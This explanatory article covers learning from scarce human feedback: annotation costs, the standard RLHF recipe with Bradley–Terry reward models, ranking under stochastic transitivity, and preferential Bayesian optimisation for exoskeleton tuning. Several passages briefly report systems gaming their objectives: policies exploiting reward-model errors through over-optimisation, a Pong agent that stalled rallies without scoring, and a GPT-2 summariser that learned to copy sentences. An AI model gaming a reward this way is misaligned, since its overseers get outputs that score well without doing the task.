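# Learning from scarce human feedback when the form of human preferences is unknown

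## The problem of an unknown score and a small budget of human judgements

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system using people's judgements of its outputs instead of a goal written by a programmer. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a summary, a legal memo or the movement of a simulated robot. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write the goal down. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. They add that hand-written goals often contain loopholes that let a system score highly without doing the task.

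A person can tell how good any one output is, but nobody knows the formula behind those verdicts. This unknown function is called the scoring function, or score; papers also call it the reward or the utility. Researchers see only judgements, each of which is either a comparison of two outputs or a rating of one. Comparisons give ordinal feedback, which shows which output is better, while cardinal feedback also shows by how much. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, traces the preference for comparisons to a 1920s finding that people sometimes find comparing easier than evaluating directly, and notes that comparing still takes a lot of effort. A system can produce far more outputs than anyone has time to read, so the learner has to infer the score for all of them from the few that people have judged.

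### What a judgement costs

The cheapest judgements are short labels from crowd workers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers paid £9 an hour marked TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents per comment. Comparisons cost more because the worker has to read two outputs. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained models to predict people's preferences, annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) uses $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowd workers in 2022.

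Human judgements cost more when the outputs are long or technical. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long responses. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers planned on six pairs of programs an hour, with written reasons, at roughly €15 an hour, or €2.50 a pair. Unreliable workers also raise the cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people read the word "they", 100 labels cost $41, but 100 usable labels cost $93 because the researchers also had to pay for the answers they discarded.

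Expert judgements cost much more. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 lawyers assess legal work written by a language model. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 minutes for scoring one output on a list of criteria. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on the lawyer, so a median comparison cost $4 or $32. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, experts took over an hour per comparison on average. Mercor, a firm that recruits experts for AI work, states an average rate of $86 an hour, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites advertisements offering $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts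 also disagree with one another. The *GDPval* experts agreed 71% of the time, and a lawyer in *JudgmentBench* agreed with the majority of the others 66% of the time.

A language model can supply comparisons for far less. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per pair to have one model write the conversations and another pick the better response. With $1,000, they could buy 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness. The judging model is an example of a stand-in score, a cheap, computable score used in place of a person's judgement.

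### The standard recipe

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Engineers first train a model on good example answers. The resulting model is called the reference policy, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Later training should keep the new policy fairly close to the reference.

Next, people compare pairs of outputs, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the score of any output. The data contain picks and no scores, so this step needs an assumption about how scores lead to picks. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It posits one score s for every output and sets the probability that a person picks output A over output B at

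P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

In this model, the probability that a person picks A over B is a logistic function of A's score minus B's. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and people pick A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Training infers the scores from the picks. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual pick. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty small. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of the scores is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not recover it.

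In the last stage the engineers train the policy itself. It earns the predicted score of its outputs and pays a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

average score − β × KL distance

The KL distance measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1, the reference policy produces each half the time, and β is 1. Keeping the reference policy gives an expected score of 1.5 with no penalty. Always producing A gives a score of 2 and a penalty of 0.69, for a net 1.31. The best policy produces A 73% of the time, for a net 1.62. Halving β raises that share to 88%. In general, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(s/β), where s is the output's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only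 an estimate, and a policy optimised too hard against it exploits its errors, a failure known as over-optimisation.

Banerjee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that rearranges this last formula so that engineers can train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

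Paul Christiano, one of the recipe's originators, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train on expensive human evaluations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment that did most to change this view. The goal was to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The robot began with random movements. From time to time a person saw two clips of it, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one closer to a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy learned from the reward model. There was no reference policy to stay close to.

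OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to flip, land upright and flip again from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Hopper gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

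The experiment favoured the method in some ways. The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, and short clips are quick to judge. Contractors on the other tasks needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 spent on computing. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When they all came at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

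A backflip has no official score, so people can only judge the result by eye. For eight standard robot tasks that do have a score, Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated judge, a program that answers in place of a person by using the true score. With 700 comparisons from this program, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true score. Comparisons from real people were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's, except on one task where they worked better.

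### Three assumptions inside "parametric form"

A parametric form is a formula for the score or for people's choices that is fixed in advance except for a limited set of numbers to fit. The term combines three assumptions that a method can make or drop separately.

One assumption concerns the form of the score. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the score of a clip is the sum of rewards for its individual moments, each of which depends only on what the robot senses and does at that moment. This is enough for a single backflip, but a double backflip requires counting rotations, which can't be done from a single moment. *Preference Transformer* (2023) let the reward depend on the whole history of the movement, and the simulated robot Hopper learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons. An agent trained with the moment-by-moment reward failed to learn it.

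Another assumption concerns the link, the function that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks the first output. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve, so the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that their contractors answer at random 10% of the time, even when one clip is obviously better.

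Fitting a score to human judgements also assumes that a single score exists. Raheja and Pochhi list two ways this assumption fails. First, a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Second, different people may want different things. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot then identify the separate groups, so rankings of three or more outputs are needed. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as incomparable and left those pairs out of the data.

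The standard recipe is hard to place on a scale from parametric to open. Its reward model is a large neural network that can represent almost any function of the outputs, but the recipe always assumes a logistic link and a single score.

### Error from a wrong form and error from few data

Whatever form a learner adopts, its error has two parts:

true score − fitted score = (true score − best score the form allows) + (best score the form allows − fitted score)

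The gap in the first bracket comes from assuming the wrong form, so more data cannot remove it. Limited data causes the gap in the second bracket. For a form with d free parameters fitted to n comparisons, the square of this second gap typically shrinks in proportion to d/n, so four times as much data halves the gap.

Suppose a reader likes answers of 200 words best, but the learner assumes that the reader's score is a straight-line function of length. If the judged answers are spread evenly from 50 to 300 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, so the learner recommends 300 words, even though the reader prefers any length between 100 and 300. More comparisons would make the estimate of the slope more exact but would not correct the recommendation.

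A wrong link function can do similar harm. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time, but the learner assumes plain Bradley–Terry. An output that is truly 6 points above a baseline wins 94.8% of its comparisons with the baseline, so the learner estimates a gap of 2.9. A true gap of 2.5 shrinks much less, to 2.0. Now suppose one policy scores 6 points above the baseline on half of all requests and ties on the rest, while another scores 2.5 points above it on every request. The true average gaps are 3 and 2.5, but the learner estimates 1.45 and 2.0, so it chooses the worse policy even with unlimited data.

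One reason to leave the form open is that a small sample can hardly reveal that an assumed form is wrong. Under plain Bradley–Terry, an output 6 points better loses about one comparison in 400. If 10% of answers are random, it loses about one in 20. Even then, a run of 20 comparisons would show no loss about a third of the time, and few projects show people the same pair 20 times. A learner that adopts a form on a small budget can therefore barely test it, and if the form is wrong, later data will make the learner more confident without correcting the error.

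The opposing argument is that a learner needs more judgements when it assumes less about the form of preferences. A learner that assumed nothing would have to treat every pair of outputs as a separate question. A hundred outputs make 4,950 pairs, and each pair would need about 100 judgements to estimate the probability that people prefer one output to the other to within roughly five percentage points. At $1.30 a judgement, the total would be about $640,000. Making mild assumptions lowers the cost, but even for a score known only to be smooth, the cost rises steeply with the number of features that matter.

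Suppose a simple form has 5 free parameters and a permanent squared error of 0.04, while a flexible form has 100 free parameters and no permanent error. Suppose also that limited data adds an error of exactly d/n, where d is the number of free parameters and n is the number of comparisons. The simple form is then more accurate up to 2,375 comparisons. Collecting that many costs about $3,100 at $1.30 each, or over $200,000 if each takes an hour at Mercor's average rate. However, this calculation requires knowing the permanent error, which a small sample does not reveal.

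Experiments give some support to each side. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, on human comparisons of summaries. Before training, a model judge rated its summaries above the reference ones 41% of the time. After training on 230 comparisons, the figure fell to 20%, and it took about 6,000 comparisons, which cost $7,800, to return to the starting level. They suspect that a small training set damages an existing skill before it adds anything. This fits the warning about flexible learners, but they did not vary the model's flexibility, so they cannot show that it caused the drop. The double backflip supports the other side, because the more flexible form succeeded there with only 300 comparisons. Extra flexibility seems worthwhile when it is added to the part of the form that was wrong.

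### Surrogate targets, fidelity and tractability

Because the true score is unknown, every method estimates or optimises a surrogate target in its place. In the standard recipe, this is the output of the reward model. A method that doesn't assume a form for human preferences may target something less informative than a full score, such as the order of the outputs, the best output in a set, or the rate at which one policy's outputs beat another's.

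Fidelity is how closely the surrogate target matches what people want. Tractability is whether a learner can estimate and optimise the target with the judgements and computing power available. Synthetic comparisons are highly tractable because they cost only a cent or two each, but their fidelity depends on the model judge. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge they used for evaluation against two of the researchers, on 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with the researchers 66% to 78% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries.

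Fidelity can also be lost in the judgements themselves, before any model is fitted. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a language model that learned to summarise from 60,000 human labels, where simpler tasks had needed 5,000. The labellers preferred summaries made of sentences copied whole from the source, because the instructions had asked them only to check accuracy. The model learned to copy, which matched the labellers' preferences but was not what the researchers wanted. Yang and colleagues found a subtler problem among their lawyers, who tended to prefer the better of two legal documents, which was usually also the longer one. The researchers reversed which document was longer, asked again, and estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better document. They could not tell how much of that was bias,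 because good legal work is often long.

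## Estimating choice probabilities from an ordering assumption alone

A learner can drop both the score and the logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model and assume only that some outputs are better than others and that people's choices broadly respect that order. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) worked out how accurately a learner can then estimate choice probabilities in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*. With one comparison of every pair, the best possible method is nearly as accurate as one that knows the right link in advance. However, they knew of no practical way to run that method on a long list of outputs.

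### The table of choice probabilities

For a fixed list of n items, such as 100 answers to the same request, the surrogate target is an n × n table whose entry M(i,j) is the probability that a person picks item i over item j. The person must pick one of the two, so M(j,i) = 1 − M(i,j), and the diagonal entries equal 1/2 by convention. With 100 items, this leaves 4,950 unknown probabilities. If people compare each pair only once, the learner needs an assumption that connects the entries.

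Shah and colleagues assume strong stochastic transitivity. This condition holds if there is a ranking of the items such that, whenever i ranks above j,

M(i,k) ≥ M(j,k) for every item k

Of any two items, the better one beats any third item at least as often as the worse one does. If the rows and columns of the probability matrix are ordered from best to worst item, the probabilities never fall from left to right along a row and never rise down a column. The learner does not know the ranking in advance.

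Any model with a single score and a link that never decreases satisfies this condition, including Bradley–Terry. The condition comes from psychology, and Shah and colleagues cite several experiments in which it fitted people's choices better than any standard link did. In one of these, Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) reported that their data "soundly rejected" the parametric curves they tried, while strong transitivity usually held.

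### Four cars that no score fits

A table of choice probabilities can satisfy strong transitivity even though no set of scores and link function could produce it. In this example from Shah and colleagues, each entry is the probability that people choose the row's car over the column's car.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| Car 2 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
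| Car 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 |
| Car 4 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 |

Suppose a score s and some link did produce these numbers. Car 1 beats car 2 more often (6/8) than car 3 beats car 4 (5/8), so the score gaps must satisfy

s(1) − s(2) > s(3) − s(4)

Adding s(2) − s(3) to both sides gives

s(1) − s(3) > s(2) − s(4)

Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but in the table the first figure is 7/8 and the second is 8/8. The argument assumes only that the link never decreases, so choosing a different curve, or learning one from data, would not help.

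Such choices can arise when people weigh more than one quality. Shah and colleagues imagine that cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre of fuel and that their comfort falls in the same order. Buyers always take a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort, with some randomness. They therefore always choose car 2 over car 4, because it goes 12 kilometres further. Cars 1 and 3 differ by only 8 kilometres, so buyers choose between them by comfort and, because of the randomness, sometimes take car 3.

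Disagreement between people can produce the same table even if each person is consistent. Suppose that four of every eight buyers rank the cars 1, 2, 3, 4; two rank them 2, 1, 4, 3; one ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3; and one ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4. A randomly chosen buyer then picks between the cars with the probabilities above. Some other mixtures of consistent rankings violate the ordering assumption because the majority preferences form a cycle.

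Proposition 1 of the same work extends the example to longer lists. For any n of at least 4, some tables satisfy strong transitivity but have an average squared distance of at least a fixed constant from every table that a score and a link can produce. One such table replaces each car in the example with a group of n/4 equally good cars. The proof gives a small constant, at least 1/2,048, which is equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in every probability.

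This misfit distorts the estimated choice probabilities but need not change which item ranks first. When people compare all pairs equally often, fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the items by their number of wins. Under strong transitivity, that ranking is correct given enough comparisons, so someone who only wants to find the best of the four cars can still do so while assuming the logistic curve. The probabilities matter when a learner has to weigh a large advantage on some requests against a small one on others.

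### Nearly the parametric rate from one comparison per pair

Theorem 1 concerns the best possible method, judged on whichever table is hardest for it. Its average squared error over the entries lies between

c/n and C(log n)²/n

where c and C are constants and n is now the number of items, not the number of comparisons. For a model with a known link such as the logistic curve, the corresponding error is of order 1/n. The far larger set of tables therefore costs at most a logarithmic factor.

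A rough count makes this less surprising. Bradley–Terry fits n scores to about n²/2 comparisons, a ratio of 2/n. Strong transitivity replaces the scores with an unknown ranking. For 100 items, identifying one of the roughly 9 × 10^157 possible rankings takes only about 525 yes-or-no answers, and the learner has 4,950 noisy ones. Once the ranking is roughly clear, neighbouring entries must have similar values over much of the table, so the learner can pool the choices observed for them.

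The lower limit on the error comes from a simple case. Suppose the ranking is known and each item always beats those two or more places below it. The only unknowns are the n − 1 probabilities that an item beats the one just below it, which can lie anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The learner sees one choice for each of these pairs, so no method can estimate the probabilities well. Together with the probabilities of the reverse outcomes, they make up about 2/n of the table.

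If people compare only a random share p of the pairs, the error grows to order 1/(pn), again up to logarithms. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, an average squared error of 0.01 then takes about 50 comparisons per item, or 50,000 for 1,000 items, which costs $65,000 at the crowd-worker price of $1.30 per comparison. The ordering assumption helps most when comparisons are scarce. As *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (2018) points out, a learner with an extremely large number of comparisons can ignore the structure and still be optimal in the worst case.

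### The price in computation

The method behind the theorem finds the table closest to the observed picks among all tables that satisfy strong transitivity. A direct search fits a table for every possible ranking. Shah and colleagues suspected that no algorithm could find the exact closest table in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Singular-value thresholding is a fast alternative. It treats the table of picks as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The ranking shows up mainly in a few strong patterns, while the randomness of single picks spreads over many weak ones. The method subtracts a threshold of 2.1√n from every strength, discards any pattern with nothing left, and adds up the rest. Its error is of order 1/√n. No analysis could prove a better rate for this method, because on some tables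 too much of the real order lies in patterns weak enough to be discarded.

At n = 100, with constants and logarithms left out, the exhaustive search has an average squared error of 0.01 and the fast method 0.1. Their square roots give typical errors of 10 and 32 percentage points. Guessing 50% for every pair gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the fast method improves on guessing only modestly. Estimating each pair separately would take 25 comparisons per pair to guarantee a squared error of 0.01, and would cost about $161,000 instead of $6,400.

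At 100 items, the logarithmic factor (log n)² is about 21. With all constants equal to one, the proven upper limit on the exhaustive search's error is therefore 0.21, worse than the fast method's 0.1. The exhaustive search has the lower limit only above about 5,500 items. Its true error at 100 items may be much closer to 0.01, but Theorem 1 does not establish that.

In simulations, Shah and colleagues compared singular-value thresholding, which assumes no parametric form, with the Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve as its link. The Thurstone fit did well on data from the Thurstone or Bradley–Terry models. It failed when the better item won 90% of the time in every pair, however far apart the two items ranked. Its error stayed constant as the list grew, while the error of singular-value thresholding kept shrinking. The Thurstone model cannot match such data because its link is smooth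 and rising. If item 1 beats item 2 and item 2 beats item 3 with probability 90%, such a link requires item 1 to beat item 3 more often than that. A labeller who makes careless mistakes at a fixed rate would produce data of this kind.

### How far later work closed the gap

The simplest way to rank items is to count their wins. However, when two items differ only against a small group of opponents, the randomness in the other comparisons hides the difference. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018), in *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier*, roughly sorted the opponents, grouped those of similar strength, and compared items by their wins against each group. This was the first efficient method to achieve an error below order 1/√n on every strongly transitive table, with an error of about n^(−3/4).

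*Better Algorithms for Estimating Non-Parametric Models in Crowd-Sourcing and Rank Aggregation* (Liu and Moitra, 2020) identified n^(−3/4) as the natural barrier for methods that order two items without using the rest of the table. Its algorithm uses the whole table and reaches about n^(−5/6) in nearly linear time. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2023) matched that rate with a different method that also handles missing comparisons. This algorithm repeatedly takes a group of items it cannot yet order and finds items that clearly rank above and below the group. These items set upper and lower limits on how the group can perform against each opponent. If the limits for an opponent nearly meet, that opponent cannot help to separate the group, so the algorithm ignores it and uses the others.

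The table shows average squared error with constants and logarithms left out. The top row is an earlier analysis of singular-value thresholding by Chatterjee.

| Method | Rate | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee | n^(−1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Shah and colleagues, fast method | n^(−1/2) | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright | n^(−3/4) | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| Liu and Moitra; Pilliat and colleagues | n^(−5/6) | 0.022 | 0.00046 |
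| Exhaustive search | n^(−1) | 0.010 | 0.00010 |

The remaining gap is a factor of n^(1/6), or about 2.2 for 100 items. Pilliat and colleagues closed the gap for a more general model, in which workers answer questions and a better worker does at least as well on every question. Many researchers had conjectured that no efficient method could be optimal for that model. *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025) reports that, under strong transitivity, the best known efficient rate still fell short of the optimum in December 2025. It calls finding an optimal efficient algorithm for a closely related model an important open problem.

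Restricting the tables also removes most of the gap. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (Mao, Weed and Rigollet, 2017) studies the case where the better item wins with the same fixed probability in every pair. Its algorithm ranks the items by wins, treats the clear-cut pairs as settled, recounts with less noise, and repeats. It takes about n² steps, and the error of its ranking is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

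### Weaker forms of transitivity

Strong transitivity has two weaker versions, called moderate and weak transitivity. Suppose people pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Strong transitivity requires them to pick A over C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two figures. Moderate transitivity requires at least 70%, the smaller figure. Weak transitivity requires at least 50%, so that majority preferences never contradict each other.

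The weaker versions look more realistic, but Shah and colleagues proved that they gain almost nothing over no assumption for estimating the table of probabilities. Under either one, the worst-case error stays above a positive constant however long the list is. To prove this, they number the items by rank and suppose that people are equally likely to choose either item in every pair, except pairs where an odd-numbered item ranks above an even-numbered one. Each of these exceptional pairs has one odd and one even item, so any third item wins half the time against one of them. Moderate transitivity then requires only that the higher-ranked item in the pair win at least half the time. About n²/8 probabilities can therefore take any value from 1/2 to 1 independently, and the learner sees only one choice for each.

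Weak transitivity can be enough to learn the ranking, even when the data are insufficient to estimate the probabilities. Mao, Weed and Rigollet also considered tables that violate strong transitivity, provided the better item of each pair wins with probability at least 1/2 + λ, for some fixed positive λ. With one comparison per pair, the share of pairs that the best estimate puts in the wrong order shrinks like 1/(λ²n). In general, the estimator that achieves this again takes too much computation to be practical. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether a particular set of choices satisfies weak transitivity.

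### Low-rank tables without a ranking

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) drops the ranking and assumes instead that a few patterns explain most of the table. It works with log-odds, which the logistic curve turns into probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for items i and j are s(i) − s(j), so the table has rank two, meaning that it combines two independent patterns. A different table of rank two can describe a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The paper allows higher ranks but limits the combined strength of the patterns, measured by the sum of their singular values, to C·n. A larger C permits more complicated preferences.

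Finding the best table under this limit is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. If people compare a random share p of the pairs, the average squared error is of order C/√(pn), and Lee and Chen proved that no method can do better in general. When C is fixed and people compare every pair, this matches the 1/√n rate that singular-value thresholding achieves under strong transitivity. Earlier models of this type needed heavy computation and had no error bounds. The method still needs a link, and Lee and Chen use the logistic curve, though they note that others would work.

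Their main example is professional matches of the video game StarCraft II, where different strategies counter one another. In the best-predicting model, more than 70% of triples of players violated stochastic transitivity, and the method predicted matches better than Bradley–Terry. On professional tennis, where transitivity largely holds, it remained competitive. Both datasets record contests between players, so they do not show how often people's judgements of outputs are intransitive. Without a ranking, there may also be no best item. Lee and Chen suggest scoring each item by its average strength within a chosen group, which is similar to the win-rate targets discussed later.

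### Pairs and outputs that nobody has compared

The accuracy results above require comparisons of all pairs or of a random sample. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies estimation when the design fixes which pairs people see. Under a parametric model with a known link, a chain of comparisons connecting every item to every other is enough, because score gaps add up along the chain. This argument does not carry over to an ordering assumption alone, which does not define score gaps.

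Suppose people compare 99 answers only with one baseline answer, and each of the 99 wins 75% of the time. Even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the results are consistent with any ranking of the 99. Pananjady and colleagues' lower bound puts the worst-case squared error for this design at 0.24 or more, about the same as guessing 50% for every pair. For many common designs, assigning items to positions at random makes accurate estimation possible, but only on average over the assignments.

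Estimating probabilities for an answer outside the list is harder. Adding one to a list of 100 creates 100 new probabilities, and the ordering assumption does not indicate where the new answer ranks until someone compares it with another. To score new answers before anyone compares them, a learner has to assume some relation between an answer's features and its score, at least that similar answers have similar scores.

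## Searching a smooth unknown score with a few dozen comparisons

Preferential Bayesian optimisation can estimate scores for outputs that nobody has compared, because it assumes that the score is smooth. Engineers use it to find the setting of a few dials that one person likes best. A typical case is tuning an exoskeleton, a motorised brace that helps its wearer walk. The wearer tries two settings and picks the more comfortable one, and the learner then proposes two more. Most of the studies below used 30 questions or fewer per search.

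### A belief over possible scores

The learner begins with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any comparisons, the score of each setting follows a normal distribution, say with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula called the kernel fixes how closely the scores of two settings move together. A common choice is

correlation = exp(−distance² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale. Settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and settings three length scales apart have a correlation of 0.01.

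The person's picks enter through a link. Most of this work uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one, so the probability of picking A over B is Φ(s(A) − s(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Under these assumptions, Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for the mean score of any setting x after a person picks A over B:

new mean of x = old mean of x + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] × Cov[s(x), s(A) − s(B)] / √(Var[s(A) − s(B)] + 1)

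Here φ is the bell curve, and τ is the expected gap between A and B divided by the same square root. Suppose A and B are far apart and the learner knows nothing about either. The gap then has a variance of 2, τ is 0, and the first fraction is 0.80. If the person picks A, A's mean rises from 0 to 0.46 and B's falls to −0.46. A third setting, C, lies one length scale from A and far from B. C's mean rises to 0.28, although nobody has tried it.

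Unexpected answers move the belief further. If the learner gave A a 93% chance of winning, the first fraction is 0.14 when A wins and 1.94 when B wins, so a win for B moves the means 14 times as far. After each answer the belief is no longer exactly normal, so the software replaces it with a close normal approximation before the next question.

### Choosing the next pair

A good question compares settings that might be excellent and whose order is still uncertain. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, drew a random score function from the current belief and tried the setting that scored highest under it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, added a multiple of the uncertainty to each setting's mean score and chose the setting with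 the highest total. They used a larger multiple for one setting in the pair, so each question compared a riskier candidate with a safer one.

Wu and Gardner's rule, the knowledge gradient, looks one step ahead. For each possible pair, the learner computes the highest of its updated mean scores after each possible answer. It averages these two figures, weighted by the probability of each answer, and asks about the pair with the largest average. In the example above, comparing A with B leaves the winner with a mean of 0.46 whichever one wins. If their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the winner's mean would rise to only 0.07, so the comparison would be much less useful.

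Earlier researchers had considered this calculation intractable for comparisons and used approximations. One of these, EUBO, picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected score, which amounts to assuming that the next answer will be correct. Wu and Gardner compared the rules on six test functions with two to seven dials, using 108 to 128 comparisons from a simulated judge. When the judge made mistakes on 10% of comparisons among the best settings, the exact rule beat all the others on five of the six functions. In a separate test without mistakes, EUBO finished slightly closer to the best score because the exact rule was too cautious.

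Most studies stop after a fixed number of questions. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* used 12, chosen after a pilot study so that people would not tire or forget the options.

A learner could instead stop once the expected gain from the best remaining question is less than the effort of asking it, but that requires measuring comfort and effort on the same scale. After the last question, the learner recommends the setting with the highest mean score.

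### What the method still assumes

A Gaussian process is non-parametric because it has no fixed list of parameters, but its kernel is a strong assumption. The kernel above allows no jumps or sharp edges, and its length scale determines how wide the peaks are. If the length scale is too long, the learner misses narrow peaks, and if it is too short, the learner can infer almost nothing about other settings from each answer.

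The method usually also assumes a known link, and the choice of link can matter. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, replaced the normal curve with the logistic one because it worked better in their tests. The next section covers methods for an unknown link.

Engineers make a further assumption when they choose which numbers to tune. Even if they assume no parametric form for the score, this choice imposes one on the outputs. Liu and colleagues described the push of a hip exoskeleton over one stride as three adjustable points joined by a fixed type of curve, which gave them six numbers to tune. If the wearer prefers a push with a different shape, the search cannot find it.

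### How many judgements a smooth score needs

For a score known only to be smooth, a classical result in statistics limits how fast any method can learn the whole function. In the worst case, the average squared error shrinks no faster than

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where n is the number of judgements, d is the number of features, and s is the smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate the score. The table shows how many judgements give an error of 0.01 when s = 2, ignoring constants. The linear score has an error of d/n.

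| Assumed score | 2 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 2,000 |
| Smooth, s = 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The trillion comes from judgements being spread more thinly as the number of features grows. A learner estimates the score at one point by averaging the judgements in a small neighbourhood around it. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the neighbourhood has width h. Differences in score within the neighbourhood add a squared error of about h⁴, and the randomness of the judgements adds about one divided by their number. Keeping each error near 0.01 takes a width of about 0.32 and about 100 judgements inside the neighbourhood. With two features, the neighbourhood covers a tenth of all outputs, so 1,000 judgements are enough. With 20 features, it covers one ten-billionth of them, so the learner needs about a trillion.

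A small sample is therefore too small to show that a simple form is wrong, but also too small to fit a flexible one accurately. Suppose a linear form has a squared error of 0.02 that more data cannot remove. With 1,000 judgements and 20 features, its total error is about 0.04, while the flexible estimate has an error of about 0.32. The flexible estimate would become more accurate than the linear one only after about 16 billion judgements, or after about 190 if there were only two features.

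The classical limit concerns direct, noisy ratings. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, showed that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct ratings when the Bradley–Terry link holds and the learner chooses the pairs. Their guarantee is mainly useful for long runs because it contains an extra term that could dominate the bound in a search of 20 questions. That term is multiplied by a constant that exceeds 22,000 when scores range from −5 to 5.

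Theory specific to this kind of search is no more reassuring for small budgets. Liu and colleagues proved a bound on how far, on average, the settings tried by their method fall short of the best one. Apart from a factor that controls exploration, the bound is proportional to √((log T)^(d+1)/T), where T is the number of comparisons and d is the number of dials. For six dials and 20 comparisons, this expression is about 10, in units where scores typically vary by 1, and it falls below 1 only after about two billion comparisons. If 20 comparisons are enough in practice, real preferences must be much simpler than the worst case.

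### Finding the best setting without learning the whole score

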